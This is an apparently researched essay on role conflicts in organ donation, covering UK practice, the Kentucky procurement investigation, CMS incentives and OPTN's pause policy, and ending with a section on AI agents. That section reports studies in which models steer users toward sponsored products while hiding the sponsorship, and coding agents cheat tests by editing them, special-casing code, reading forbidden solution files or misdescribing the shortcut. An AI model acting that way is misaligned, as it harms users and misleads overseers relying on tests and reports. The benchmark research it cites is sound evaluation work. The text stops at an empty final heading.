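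The separation continues up to the patient's death, usually in the anaesthetic room next to the operating theatre. The surgeons wait in the theatre. Specialist nurses tell them to be quiet and to finish breaking up the ice for the organs before the patient arrives, and staff in the two rooms communicate by text message or by notes under the door. Most of these measures protect the family from seeing that the patient is dying only a few metres from where surgeons are preparing to remove the organs.

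Separating the roles can cause delays. Consultants may refer a patient late if they want to finish discussing the end of treatment before they involve a nurse. One nurse described families waiting three hours to begin the conversation about donation because the staff on call were busy elsewhere.

One consultant doubted that doctors could keep donation out of their thinking, saying, "I don't think it is possible to do it." Hospitals tell doctors not to let the possibility of donation influence their end-of-life decisions, and also to refer every suitable patient.

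### The Pittsburgh protocol and the arbitrator

In the 1990s, American hospitals debated how strictly to separate the two roles. The University of Pittsburgh adopted a protocol for donation after circulatory death because patients and families asked for this kind of donation, according to a summary published by the National Academies. A 1993 paper on the protocol in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* argued that fully separating the roles is hard or impossible in practice, and that an arbitrator could make full separation unnecessary.

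The first half of that claim is partly right. The English consultant's difficulty comes from knowing that organs are useful, and no hospital can make an intensive care doctor forget that. Treatment also changes once a patient becomes a potential donor. The Institute of Medicine's *Non-Heart-Beating Organ Transplantation* (1997) cites a review of potential donors whose hearts were still beating, in which the average hospital stay cost $33,997. The reviewers judged that $17,385 of this went to care that was futile for the patient but probably necessary for recovering organs. Staff who deliver that care are working for the transplant and for the patient at the same time.

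Dividing authority is much easier. When the Institute of Medicine surveyed all 63 US organ procurement organizations, 34 had protocols for these donations in place or in preparation. The protocols differed in many ways, including the standards for determining death, but all of them separated the decision to withdraw life support from the decision to donate and required the people who declared death to be independent of those who recovered the organs. ACOT, the US government's advisory committee on transplantation, went further and called for "complete separation" between the transplant team and the team caring for the patient, but it struggled to say when a hospital should first call the procurement organization. An early call introduces donation before the decision about treatment, but a hospital without a clear duty to call may never do so.

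An arbitrator would not make separation unnecessary. Suppose a doctor who would benefit from a donation puts the patient's chance of recovery at zero when it is really one in ten. An arbitrator who reads the notes and hears the doctor's reasons will probably agree, because the notes already contain the mistake. To catch it, the arbitrator would have to examine the patient, judge the prognosis independently, and have no stake in the transplant. The hospital would then have an independent doctor judging whether treatment is futile, which is the separation the arbitrator was supposed to replace.

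If staff call the arbitrator only when they disagree, the arbitrator will miss cases in which everyone in the unit is slightly pessimistic about a patient who would make a good donor. Reviewing every case avoids this but takes more time. Withdrawal of life support is planned, so there may be time for a review, but nobody can convene one during a cardiac arrest.

An arbitrator seems more useful as an addition to separate roles, for instance when a nurse thinks the doctors are giving up too early, or in a small hospital where the coordinator can't realistically stay out of the discussion. The Institute of Medicine lists "special arbiters" among the extra safeguards that some local protocols included.

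### Does separation change how many families consent?

The best evidence comes from ACRE, a randomised trial in 79 British intensive care units, published in 2009. A telephone service assigned 201 relatives of patients who met the criteria for brain stem death to be asked about donation either by the clinical team alone or by the patient's doctor and a transplant coordinator together. The relatives did not know they were in a trial. Of the 101 relatives asked by the clinical team alone, 62 consented, compared with 57 of the 100 asked by the doctor and coordinator together.

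After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, the odds of consent with the joint approach were 0.80 times those with the usual one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 1.53, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Among the 140 requests that followed the protocol, consent was slightly more common with the joint approach (67% against 60%), but this difference could also easily be due to chance.

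ACRE tested whether adding a coordinator helps. It was not really a test of separation, because the doctor took part in both approaches. The systematic review *Interventions aimed at healthcare professionals to increase the number of organ donors* covers seven studies of extra support for relatives, and ACRE was the only one without a significant improvement. In one of the others, a Dutch hospital kept trained nurses available day and night to guide relatives, and 57.6% consented, compared with 34.6% and 39.4% at two control hospitals. But comparisons between hospitals are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the hospitals may differ in other ways.

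More recent British figures show a much larger difference. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on the Potential Donor Audit* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025, the consent rate was 63% in the 2,672 cases where a specialist nurse was present and 9% in the 239 where none was. The nurses' presence cannot explain all of that gap. Staff held 30 of the 239 conversations only to confirm that the patient had registered a refusal, and in another 18 cases the family had declined beforehand, but leaving out those 48 cases raises the 9% only to about 11%. In 61 cases staff had planned to go ahead without a nurse, and in 29 the doctor declined to have the nurse there. Doctors may leave the nurse out when they already expect the family to refuse. If a nurse's presence alone increased consent several-fold, even a trial as small as ACRE should have picked up some of the effect, although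 some of today's nurses have extra training in these conversations.

The handover has not prevented consent from falling either. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that UK family consent fell from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26, while the audit shows that nurses attended about as regularly in 2024/25 as in 2020/21. One response under way is to embed the nurses more firmly in the hospital team. That might help families, but it also brings donation staff closer to the people who decide about treatment.

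In a Dutch study, Witjes and colleagues found that 44% of families consented when the doctor raised donation in the same conversation as the futility of treatment, and 37% when the doctor left it for a later one. Yet when doctors suggested how a request could have gone better, they most often suggested leaving more time between discussing futility and raising donation. Families also consented more often when the doctor had consulted a transplant coordinator first (60% against 27%). The researchers did not record why doctors consulted a coordinator, and some may have done so because the family already seemed willing.

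The 44% result concerns when doctors raise donation with the family, so it is not a case against separation. Under the Dutch protocol, doctors decide that treatment is futile before they consider donation, even if they tell the family about both at once. A hospital could act on the result without letting the need for organs influence that decision.

*How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* found that in seven German university hospitals, who asked the family about donation did not significantly affect consent. The study recorded only the final conversation, so it would have missed the effect of earlier ones. The paper suggests that training matters more than the asker's job. All these studies measure how families respond, which is at best a sign of perceived conflict. To detect a real conflict, researchers would have to compare similar patients who could and could not donate, and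 check whether doctors stopped trying to save the potential donors sooner.

### How many people fear worse care?

In Britain, families who refuse donation rarely mention the fear of worse care that some Americans report in surveys. Of the 1,198 refusals in NHS Blood and Transplant's 2024/25 audit, staff recorded only one in which the family believed doctors might have limited treatment to make donation possible. In 187, the family thought the donation process took too long.

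The problem is probably more common than that single case suggests. Families may not want to accuse the people caring for their relative, and in 62 cases they refused so firmly that staff thought it wrong to ask why. *Understanding Why Parents Say Yes or No to Organ Donation*, a British study of parents whose child was dying or had died, identified mistrust as a barrier for 20 of the 302 who refused and for five of the 292 who consented. Mistrust is broader than suspicion about treatment, but 7% of refusals is still far more than one in 1,198.

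Georgiou and colleagues cite a survey in which most of the health workers who responded saw a conflict between saving lives and saving organs in donation after a sudden cardiac arrest.

Public confidence can also drop quickly. After critical press reports about donation after circulatory death, the procurement organization in Cleveland, Ohio, heard of no potential donors for six days, according to *Organ recovery procedure may erode public trust*. Donations there fell by about half, from 29 in April 1996 to 14 in April 1997. The organization's spokesperson blamed the coverage, but figures for one month in one city are weak evidence.

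Doctors' fear of how their actions look can harm a patient. After doctors withdraw treatment, a donor must die within about three hours for the organs to be usable, and drugs that relieve distress may also hasten death. One consultant in Cooper and Murphy's study used to avoid starting sedatives for dying donors, in case it looked like an attempt to hasten death. Colleagues eventually persuaded the consultant that donors should have the same relief as anyone else. The junior doctors who usually withdraw treatment were still unsure how much medication to give, and one hospital was writing its own checklist for them.

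## How the separation failed in American organ procurement

Donation after circulatory death used to be uncommon in the United States. The number of these donors rose from 943 in 2010 to 7,283 in 2024, when they made up 43% of all deceased donors, according to the national Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2026). As a result, procurement staff more often worked in hospitals while the possible donor was still alive, and more patients depended on the rules that keep those staff out of their care. Federal investigators found that these rules were not enough in Kentucky.

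### What investigators found in Kentucky

Network for Hope is the procurement organization for Kentucky, southwest Ohio and part of West Virginia. In September 2024, a congressional hearing covered an allegation of potentially preventable harm to a patient with a brain injury in that region in 2021. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, later reviewed the organization's records of 351 cases in which staff had attempted a donation but surgeons had not recovered any organs.

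In a letter to OPTN on 28 May 2025, HRSA (2025) reported that 103 of the 351 cases (29.3%) had concerning features, including 73 patients whose neurological condition, at the start or later, was unfavourable to donation. A patient with too much brain function may keep breathing after staff withdraw life support, and may even have a chance of recovery. Procurement staff sometimes did not properly examine patients who were sedated or paralysed by drugs, and sometimes recorded findings that did not fit the plan but went ahead with it anyway. Several of these patients showed signs of pain or discomfort around the time of the planned organ recovery.

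For at least 28 patients, the records gave no time of death, which HRSA took to suggest that they might have survived and left the hospital. In a press release that July, HHS, the US health department, said more strongly that the 28 "may not have been deceased at the time organ procurement was initiated". That wording could describe ordinary practice, because planning for this kind of donation always starts while the patient is alive, or it could describe surgery on a living person, which HRSA had not reported. A missing time of death may also be a clerical failure, and HRSA found many of those in the same files.

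HRSA looked only at attempts that ended without organs being removed, so the 29.3% is not a rate for organ donors in general. A patient who was too well to die quickly would end up in that group. But the sample leaves out the worst possible error, in which a patient who might have recovered died and became a donor, so these figures can't show whether that happened.

Some of the clearest mistakes involved drug overdoses. In 20 cases, including the one from 2021, staff failed to recognize that a patient with drug intoxication had a high level of brain function. A drug that leaves the body slowly can make a patient look permanently injured. Doctors must rule this out before they declare someone brain-dead, but no such standard applies to donation after circulatory death. The procurement organization's files contained evidence of active drug use in 98 of the 351 cases, yet its staff reported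 intoxication as the mechanism of death in only 28.

### Influence without authority

OPTN policy already barred procurement staff from guiding end-of-life care or declaring death. HRSA found that the roles of procurement staff and hospital teams in Kentucky were unclear, and that procurement staff had sometimes pre-empted the treating team's concerns about the planned care. It did not accuse the procurement staff of declaring anyone dead.

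Doing that takes no formal power. In one training scenario in OPTN's 2026 policy paper, a patient has overdosed on a narcotic. On the third day, after the family has authorised donation and the hospital has booked an operating room, the patient's neurological condition changes. The bedside nurse thinks drugs may have distorted the earlier examinations, and the attending doctor agrees. The procurement coordinator then tells the nurse and the patient's representative that the changes mean nothing, that the operation will continue and that the family's decision is final.

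The coordinator in this invented case has no right to decide any of those things. But coordinators arrange donations for a living, while a nurse in a small hospital may rarely see one and may assume the coordinator knows the rules. In Kentucky, the ratio of failed attempts to completed donations was higher at smaller hospitals and at those serving rural areas. HRSA did not give a reason. Inexperience is one possible reason, and another is that staff at small hospitals may have fewer specialists to call when they disagree with a coordinator.

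Families are supposed to be another check, since in most cases they agree to the withdrawal of treatment. HRSA found records of procurement staff approaching relatives whom the staff believed to be intoxicated or unable to understand the decision. A relative in that condition is unlikely to notice that the patient is improving or to insist on another examination.

The law had divided authority as intended in the 1968 and 2006 model acts, and the hospital's doctors could have refused to continue at any time before the patient's death. The division failed because it relied on the doctors to use that authority against people who had more experience with donation and a strong reason to continue.

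### What procurement organizations are rewarded for

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) certifies procurement organizations. Under a 2020 rule, it judges them by two rates. The donation rate is the number of donors divided by the number of hospital deaths in the region that might have led to donation, which CMS estimates from death certificates. The transplantation rate is the number of organs transplanted divided by the same number of deaths. Under the rule as adopted, an organization clearly below the national median on either rate would lose its region, and one above the median but outside the top quarter would have to compete to keep it.

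This is worth measuring because people die waiting for organs, and each procurement organization has a monopoly in its region, so a poor one loses no business to a better one. Before the new rule, organizations reported their own counts of eligible deaths and could improve their rates by counting fewer. Some objected to the rule, arguing that death certificates are a poor guide to who could have donated.

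A calculation shows what the donation rate rewards. Suppose a region has 1,000 potential donor deaths in a year and 200 donors, a rate of 20%. Staff are following one more patient, whose prognosis is doubtful.

| What happens to the patient | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| Recovers | 200 / 1,000 = 20.00% |
| Dies and donates | 201 / 1,001 = 20.08% |
| Dies without donating | 200 / 1,001 = 19.98% |

The organization does best if the patient donates. If the patient recovers, the rate doesn't change, because the calculation excludes anyone who has not died. One patient makes almost no difference to the rate, but routinely pressing on with doubtful cases can. If staff turn 50 doubtful patients into donors, the rate rises to 250 / 1,050, or 23.8%, which might be enough to move an organization above the median. Neither rate falls when a patient feels pain or a coordinator talks over a nurse.

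HRSA blamed staff practices in Kentucky and did not mention the performance measures, so the connection between the measures and those practices is an inference. HRSA had also received reports of similar patterns at several other procurement organizations. A common incentive would likely produce such similarities, but shared training and habits could too.

Procurement organizations' job is to seek donors, and separation of roles allows this as long as the hospital controls the patient's care. But the stronger the incentive to obtain organs, the more firmly the hospital has to keep that control, and CMS strengthened the incentive without giving hospital staff any more help in resisting the pressure it creates.

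The pressure is growing. According to Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* (October 2026), a Florida judge has allowed a new federal rule for removing poor performers to go ahead, which could bring more turmoil to the industry. An organization can also lose its certification over safety, and HHS threatened Network for Hope with decertification unless it carried out its corrective actions. But a manager is more likely to have the threat over performance in mind, because CMS calculates the rates routinely, whereas the safety problems in Kentucky came under federal review only after an allegation reached Congress.

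### The overseer's own conflicts

OPTN both makes policy for procurement organizations and reviews their conduct. On 12 September 2024, the day after the hearing, its standards committee asked Network for Hope for the patient's records and any internal analysis of the 2021 case. The organization replied eight days later that the case had involved donation after circulatory death, not brain death, but it sent none of the documents. The committee closed the case on 24 September without taking action.

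HRSA ordered the case reopened on 1 October, and the documents arrived within a week. Because of the committee's poor response, HRSA had OPTN set up a separate group to read a larger set of records. That group did not finish reviewing 47 cases, 13% of the total. In its four-page report, the group found "no major concerns or patterns" and a few small areas for improvement.

OPTN's board then recommended that Network for Hope investigate why it had failed to follow its own policies, including one that requires five minutes of observation after death. Failing to follow that rule seems clearly to be a major concern. A body that reads the files and still reports nothing serious may be worse than having no reviewer, because other people stop looking for problems.

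HRSA had a stake in criticising OPTN because it was already reorganising the network, and the Kentucky case helped to justify that. The July press release also made the matter partisan by blaming the Biden administration for the closed case, although HRSA had ordered it reopened under the same administration. Even so, the dates show that the committee closed the case before it had the records.

The reorganisation addressed a conflict of roles on OPTN's board. OPTN's *Revised Bylaws and Management and Membership Policies* (2024) explains that for four decades this board was also the corporate board of OPTN's contractor, the nonprofit United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). The same people had to look after the contractor's interests and judge whether it was serving patients well. UNOS began choosing its own board separately in March 2024. On 24 July, a new nonprofit, INVEST, formally became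 OPTN's board.

The standards committee closed the Kentucky case two months after that, and the report of no major concerns came the following March. This was an early test of the reform, before HRSA had held its planned special election for new directors. The separation of the two boards also addressed a different problem from the one in Kentucky, where OPTN was too easy on one of its members, not on its contractor. All procurement organizations and transplant hospitals belong to OPTN, and under the new bylaws the members still elect the directors. Network for Hope could therefore vote for the people responsible for overseeing it.

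Some of this is hard to avoid, since anyone able to judge a procurement organization has probably worked with one. Here the correction came from outside OPTN, when HRSA stopped relying on OPTN's reading of the records and read them itself.

### Letting anyone call a pause

HRSA's letter gave OPTN 180 days to propose a different kind of national safeguard, which would let the patient's family, hospital staff, transplant staff or outside contractors halt a donation if they thought the patient's brain function was improving or the patient might feel pain.

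Separating roles takes a power away from people who have a reason to misuse it. A right to pause can safely be given to everyone, including the surgeon who is waiting for the organ, because it can only be used to halt the process. A surgeon who calls a pause gives up time and perhaps the organ. Unlike separation, a pause can also catch honest mistakes. For example, a nurse who sees the patient's eyes open can stop the process.

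Under the policy OPTN developed, the patient or the patient's representative can call a pause, as can anyone working on the donation for the hospital, the procurement organization or a transplant programme. They can do so from authorisation until the surgeons clamp the main blood vessels. The procurement organization must then suspend the process, stop offering the organs, tell everyone involved and bring them together to discuss the concern. It must report the pause to OPTN within 72 hours of its start or 24 hours of its resolution, whichever comes first.

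The final policy is narrower than HRSA's request. It defines a pause as a suspension caused by an "unresolved difference of opinion" about whether the patient meets the hospital's criteria for withdrawing life support. That definition does not clearly cover a nurse who agrees that treatment should stop but fears that the patient will be in pain, or a relative who objects to the donation itself. In one of OPTN's scenarios, a registered donor's representative wants treatment withdrawn at once and no donation. The representative announces a pause, but it does not count because the disagreement is about authorisation.

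Someone also has to notice the problem and be willing to speak up. In another scenario, a nurse worries that seizure medication is hiding the patient's true condition, and the doctor on duty refuses to overturn the previous shift's decision. The nurse calls a pause. Many real nurses might not, which is why HRSA suggested triggering pauses automatically, for example when the patient's reflexes change. OPTN's committee rejected automatic triggers because a neurological change does not always indicate recovery. That is true, but missing a recovery may end a patient's life, which is worse than the delay an unnecessary pause usually causes. As a partial substitute, the policy requires the hospital and the procurement organization to confirm at least every 12 hours, and again within two hours before withdrawal, that stopping treatment is still appropriate.

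People cannot use the pause if they do not know about it. OPTN first proposed that procurement organizations explain the pause to all staff as they joined a case. After complaints that this would be too burdensome, it required the explanation at only two points, near the start of the case and just before the withdrawal of treatment. A nurse whose whole shift falls between those points may not hear about the pause during that case.

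The most serious weakness is in how a pause ends. The hospital team and the procurement organization together determine whether the patient still meets the criteria for withdrawing treatment, but in the policy's wording the procurement organization "determines that the DCD [donation after circulatory death] process can resume". The hospital can still refuse to withdraw treatment, so the procurement organization cannot overrule it. But the procurement organization has the most to gain from resuming, and it runs the meeting and writes the report on it. It would be better for a doctor from outside the case to decide whether to resume.

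The policy also sets a national minimum wait of five minutes after circulation stops. The change followed a November 2025 notice in which OPTN confirmed reports of a heartbeat or breathing returning after doctors had declared death, and in the early stages of organ recovery. OPTN described these events as extremely rare. *Organ Donation Safety and OPTN Communications* (Shults, 2025) reproduces the notice.

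The same policy weakens the separation of roles in one respect. Previously, a procurement organization had to confirm that a family had decided to withdraw treatment before raising donation with them. Now it only has to confirm that end-of-life discussions have begun. Stein (2026) reported the change for NPR in October in *Are you an organ donor?*. The change came from an earlier OPTN working group, not from HRSA's letter. An early conversation can help a family that wants to know all the options, but it goes further than the British practice of letting specialist nurses advise staff before the decision to withdraw treatment.

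The policy still states that the donation decision should not influence the decision to withdraw treatment. When OPTN asked the public how it might detect such influence, it received little useful advice. The old rule was easier to enforce because an inspector could compare the times of two conversations, but an inspector has no similar way to check a relative's reasons for withdrawing treatment.

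The policy was on the OPTN board's agenda for 20 August 2026 (OPTN, 2026). OPTN announced the policy's approval without giving a starting date, then told members to prepare and promised guidance, a webinar and answers to common questions. It is not yet known how often people will call a pause or how often a case will resume afterwards.

### Restarting circulation after death

*Normothermic regional perfusion* raises a problem that neither a pause nor a separate team can solve. Minutes after a doctor declares a patient dead because circulation has stopped, the recovery team connects the body to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs to keep them from deteriorating. Surgeons block the vessels that lead to the head so the blood does not reach the brain.

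The benefit could be large. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant and about 12 of them die each day. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, told NPR that the technique should provide more and better organs, and that it is ethical and safe if surgeons do it properly.

Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, thinks that deliberately restarting a donor's circulation after declaring death breaks the dead donor rule. Ross argues that doctors can use the loss of circulation to declare someone dead only if nobody is going to restart it, so surgeons who operate after a restart are taking organs from people who are "no longer dead".

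A more practical worry is that blood may reach the brain after all. OPTN confirmed in a November 2025 safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols*, that this had happened in extremely rare cases. A clamp can fail, or blood can bypass it through vessels that the surgeons did not know about. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to HRSA, told NPR that recovery teams had seen signs of life when blood reached the brain.

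HRSA had already directed OPTN to convene a working group in October 2025, according to OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*. On 6 November 2026, the board approved the first phase of a national policy, which takes effect on 6 December. Under the policy, surgeons should clamp the vessels and also cut openings above the clamps, so that any blood that gets past drains away before it reaches the brain. The policy also recommends against giving donors drugs that would paralyse them, because these could hide a movement that would warn the team that something was wrong.

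Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, and critics point out that most surgeons already cut the vessels. Morgan also objects that the board used an emergency procedure to adopt the policy before the public could comment. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, thinks OPTN should have settled the basic questions first. Acting quickly had some merit, since surgeons were already using the technique without a national standard. But a national standard also makes the technique look acceptable, and hospitals that had held back may now start using it.

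*Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), from the procurement organizations' trade association, AOPO, stresses that the procedure begins only after the patient's own medical team has independently determined death. That answers a worry about conflicting roles, but it does not answer Ross, whose objection concerns what the other team does next and is just as strong if everyone keeps to their role. Even a hospital doctor with no interest in the transplant, who waits five minutes and finds no circulation before declaring death, may be wrong to call the loss of circulation irreversible when another team is about to reverse it.

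A defender of the procedure can reply that only the brain matters, because a patient whose brain receives no blood will never regain consciousness, even if the pump supplies the liver. This is a reasonable view of death, but the doctor at the bedside applied a different test. It also means that the patient stays dead only if the recovery team's clamps and cuts work. The team would then have part of the role of determining death, which the laws on organ donation took away from the people who remove the organs.

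A hospital could separate the roles again by having an independent surgeon block the vessels, but that surgeon would still need to know whether a person is dead when their blood is circulating everywhere except the brain.

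## Where one AI agent holds two conflicting roles

An AI agent can have conflicting roles even though it has no salary and no patients waiting for a liver, because a conflict requires only two tasks that work against each other. Companies already give agents such tasks. A shopping agent may have to advise a customer and also promote what its owner wants to sell. A programming agent may have to write code while it has access to the tests that show whether the code works. Researchers can measure these conflicts more directly than anyone has in intensive care, because they can give the same agent the same job with and without the conflict.

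### Serving the user and the company

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), uses Amazon's shopping agent as its main example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", which buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of "Alexa for Shopping", which also recommends products based on the shopper's history. Shoppers get more choice, but Amazon has an incentive to keep them in the app and steer them towards its advertisers. Amazon also does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others. The brief identifies this incentive but does not show that the agent steers anyone.

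Experiments show that many models will favour a company's sponsors over the user's interests when the company suggests it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything, suggested favouring certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

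When the user asked to book a particular flight from another airline, the models often brought up the sponsored flight. They stated no false facts about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted a formula to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β* × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ) / *W* + *γ* × *r* × *c*ₛ

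Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the cheaper flight, *W* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. *α* is the model's tendency towards the sponsored flight before the user's loss or the company's gain is counted, and *β* and *γ* are the weights on that loss and gain. A doctor deciding whether to continue treatment might similarly put a weight on each recipient's life. If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the extra $750 is 7.5% of the wealth of a user with $10,000, but less than 0.4% for a user with $200,000. At a commission of 20%, the company earns $270 from either user.

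Most models had a moderate or high *α* and gave some weight to the user's loss, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This may be partly because models that nearly always recommended the sponsored flight could hardly recommend it more often. Still, the inconsistent response suggests that the conflict comes mainly from the instruction and much less from the commission. If so, a company could remove most of the conflict by deleting one sentence from the system prompt.

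Adding a sentence that tells the model to act only in the customer's interest is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues tried this, most models favored the customer more, but many still fell well short of following the instruction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini became more likely to recommend the sponsored flight, often doing so more than 90% of the time.

Users can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten models with public weights and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten public models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. But the user has to suspect a problem and know what to ask for. In another experiment, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user said they were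 in financial distress. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday loan in all 200 trials.

The customers described above were simulated. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied real people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked one book in five as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
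|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The difference the labels made could easily be due to chance. This fits the earlier experiments, in which disclosure did little to protect people. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

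It is less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse than the others on average. Participants were also about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, however they had found it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the general point that a model's choice of product does not measure how well off the user ends up. The loss is clearer when a user pays twice as much for a flight.

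Companies can reasonably promote their partners, and customers don't expect a shop assistant to recommend a cheaper shop. The conflict matters more when a company presents its agent as working for the user, especially if the agent can spend the user's money. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure then helps even less than usual, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. They propose a legal duty of loyalty, modelled on those of doctors and lawyers, that would forbid companies from steering users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm users' interests.

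The aim would be to remove the benefit instead of separating the roles, as with the French rule on doctors who might inherit. But an overpriced hotel booking is much harder to spot than a doctor named in a will, and the loss may be too small for anyone to sue over. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept this and want regulators to enforce the duty too.

### Doing the work and reaching the tests

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. An agent that can read or change the tests may find it easier to make them pass than to write code that works.

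*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI agents cheat to pass tests. It uses existing programming tasks, with the tests changed to contradict the written description. If the description implies that a function should return 4, the altered test might pass only if it returns 5. The instructions were to follow the description, so any agent that passed had cheated. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time.

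Some agents edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

This matters to an owner who relies on the tests. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs, ten of which have a faulty test. It does the other 90 properly and cheats on five of the ten. The owner sees 95 passes, cannot tell which five are false, and misses five chances to learn that a test was wrong.

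Cheating rates among newer models vary widely. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that four models from 2026 each cheated on between 78% and 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks. The same four cheated at most 2% of the time on *EvilGenie* (2025), in which agents can also view and edit their tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports rates on the ImpossibleBench puzzles of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A low cheating rate on one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another setting.

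Roth and colleagues also left the solutions and grading tests for 89 tasks in a folder that the agent could open. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs. This fell to 15.9% with a vague warning to avoid unintended ways of solving the task, and to zero with an instruction not to access files with solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7% of runs without a warning and in 59.8% with the vague one. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when told not to read that particular folder.

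The figures from runs without a warning probably overstate the misconduct, since a human programmer might also look in an unlocked folder. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The runs with warnings are better evidence of misconduct. In one of them, GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the folder's contents, reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

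### What reduces the cheating

The wording of the prompt greatly affects how often a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory puzzles from 92% to 1% by replacing a loose prompt with one instructing it to stop and explain any flawed test. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same 60 impossible tasks with different sentences added to the prompt. The model cheated on 22 tasks with no added sentence, eight with a notice that an AI would review the session, six with the sentence "This session is recorded", and one with a ban on special treatment of the tests.

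A sentence in an agent's instructions can also make cheating more likely. In experiments from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents knew that cheating was against the rules. When nothing in their instructions mentioned how work was accepted, four of 68 cheated. Among agents who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. That sentence told them what would count as success but gave them no new access to the tests.

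Relying on instructions is a problem because whoever writes them has to foresee the shortcut. For this reason, Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic case, and it was the one under which GPT-5.6 Sol still opened the files in about one run in six.

Restricting access depends less on the agent's cooperation. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks, understandably, since programmers learn from failed tests too. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still write code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

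The value of read-only tests therefore depends on how a model cheats. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to get a pass by any means necessary. When the tests were editable, 98.2% of its shortcuts involved changing them. Read-only tests would have blocked nearly all of those, but not the cheats that Ghosh found, because the Claude models left the tests alone and wrote special cases into their own code. In a separate check by Jiang and colleagues, with read-only tests and a neutral prompt, the small model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of runs, but the prompts differed so much that the low rate cannot be attributed to the read-only tests alone.

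Another option is to give the agent an acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

Of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, 16 were already in the agent's first version of the code, written before it had run any test. Watching for agents that fail repeatedly is therefore not enough to catch cheating when it starts.

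Asking the agent for a report is surprisingly useful. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent admitted the special case in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases. A doctor who has become slightly too pessimistic about a potential donor may not know it, and so could not admit it. But agents do not always describe their shortcuts plainly. In one ImpossibleBench run, Claude Opus 4.1 defended code that fitted the faulty test as a way to keep older programs working, and the AI model checking for cheating accepted this. Like the heart-lung machine in the Wada case, the code had a possible innocent explanation, and the checker had little to go on except the agent's own account.

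Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an OpenAI evaluation in which agents broke into another company's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which the AI evaluator METR published, they conclude that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored, and less to steal answers.

### What carries over from medicine

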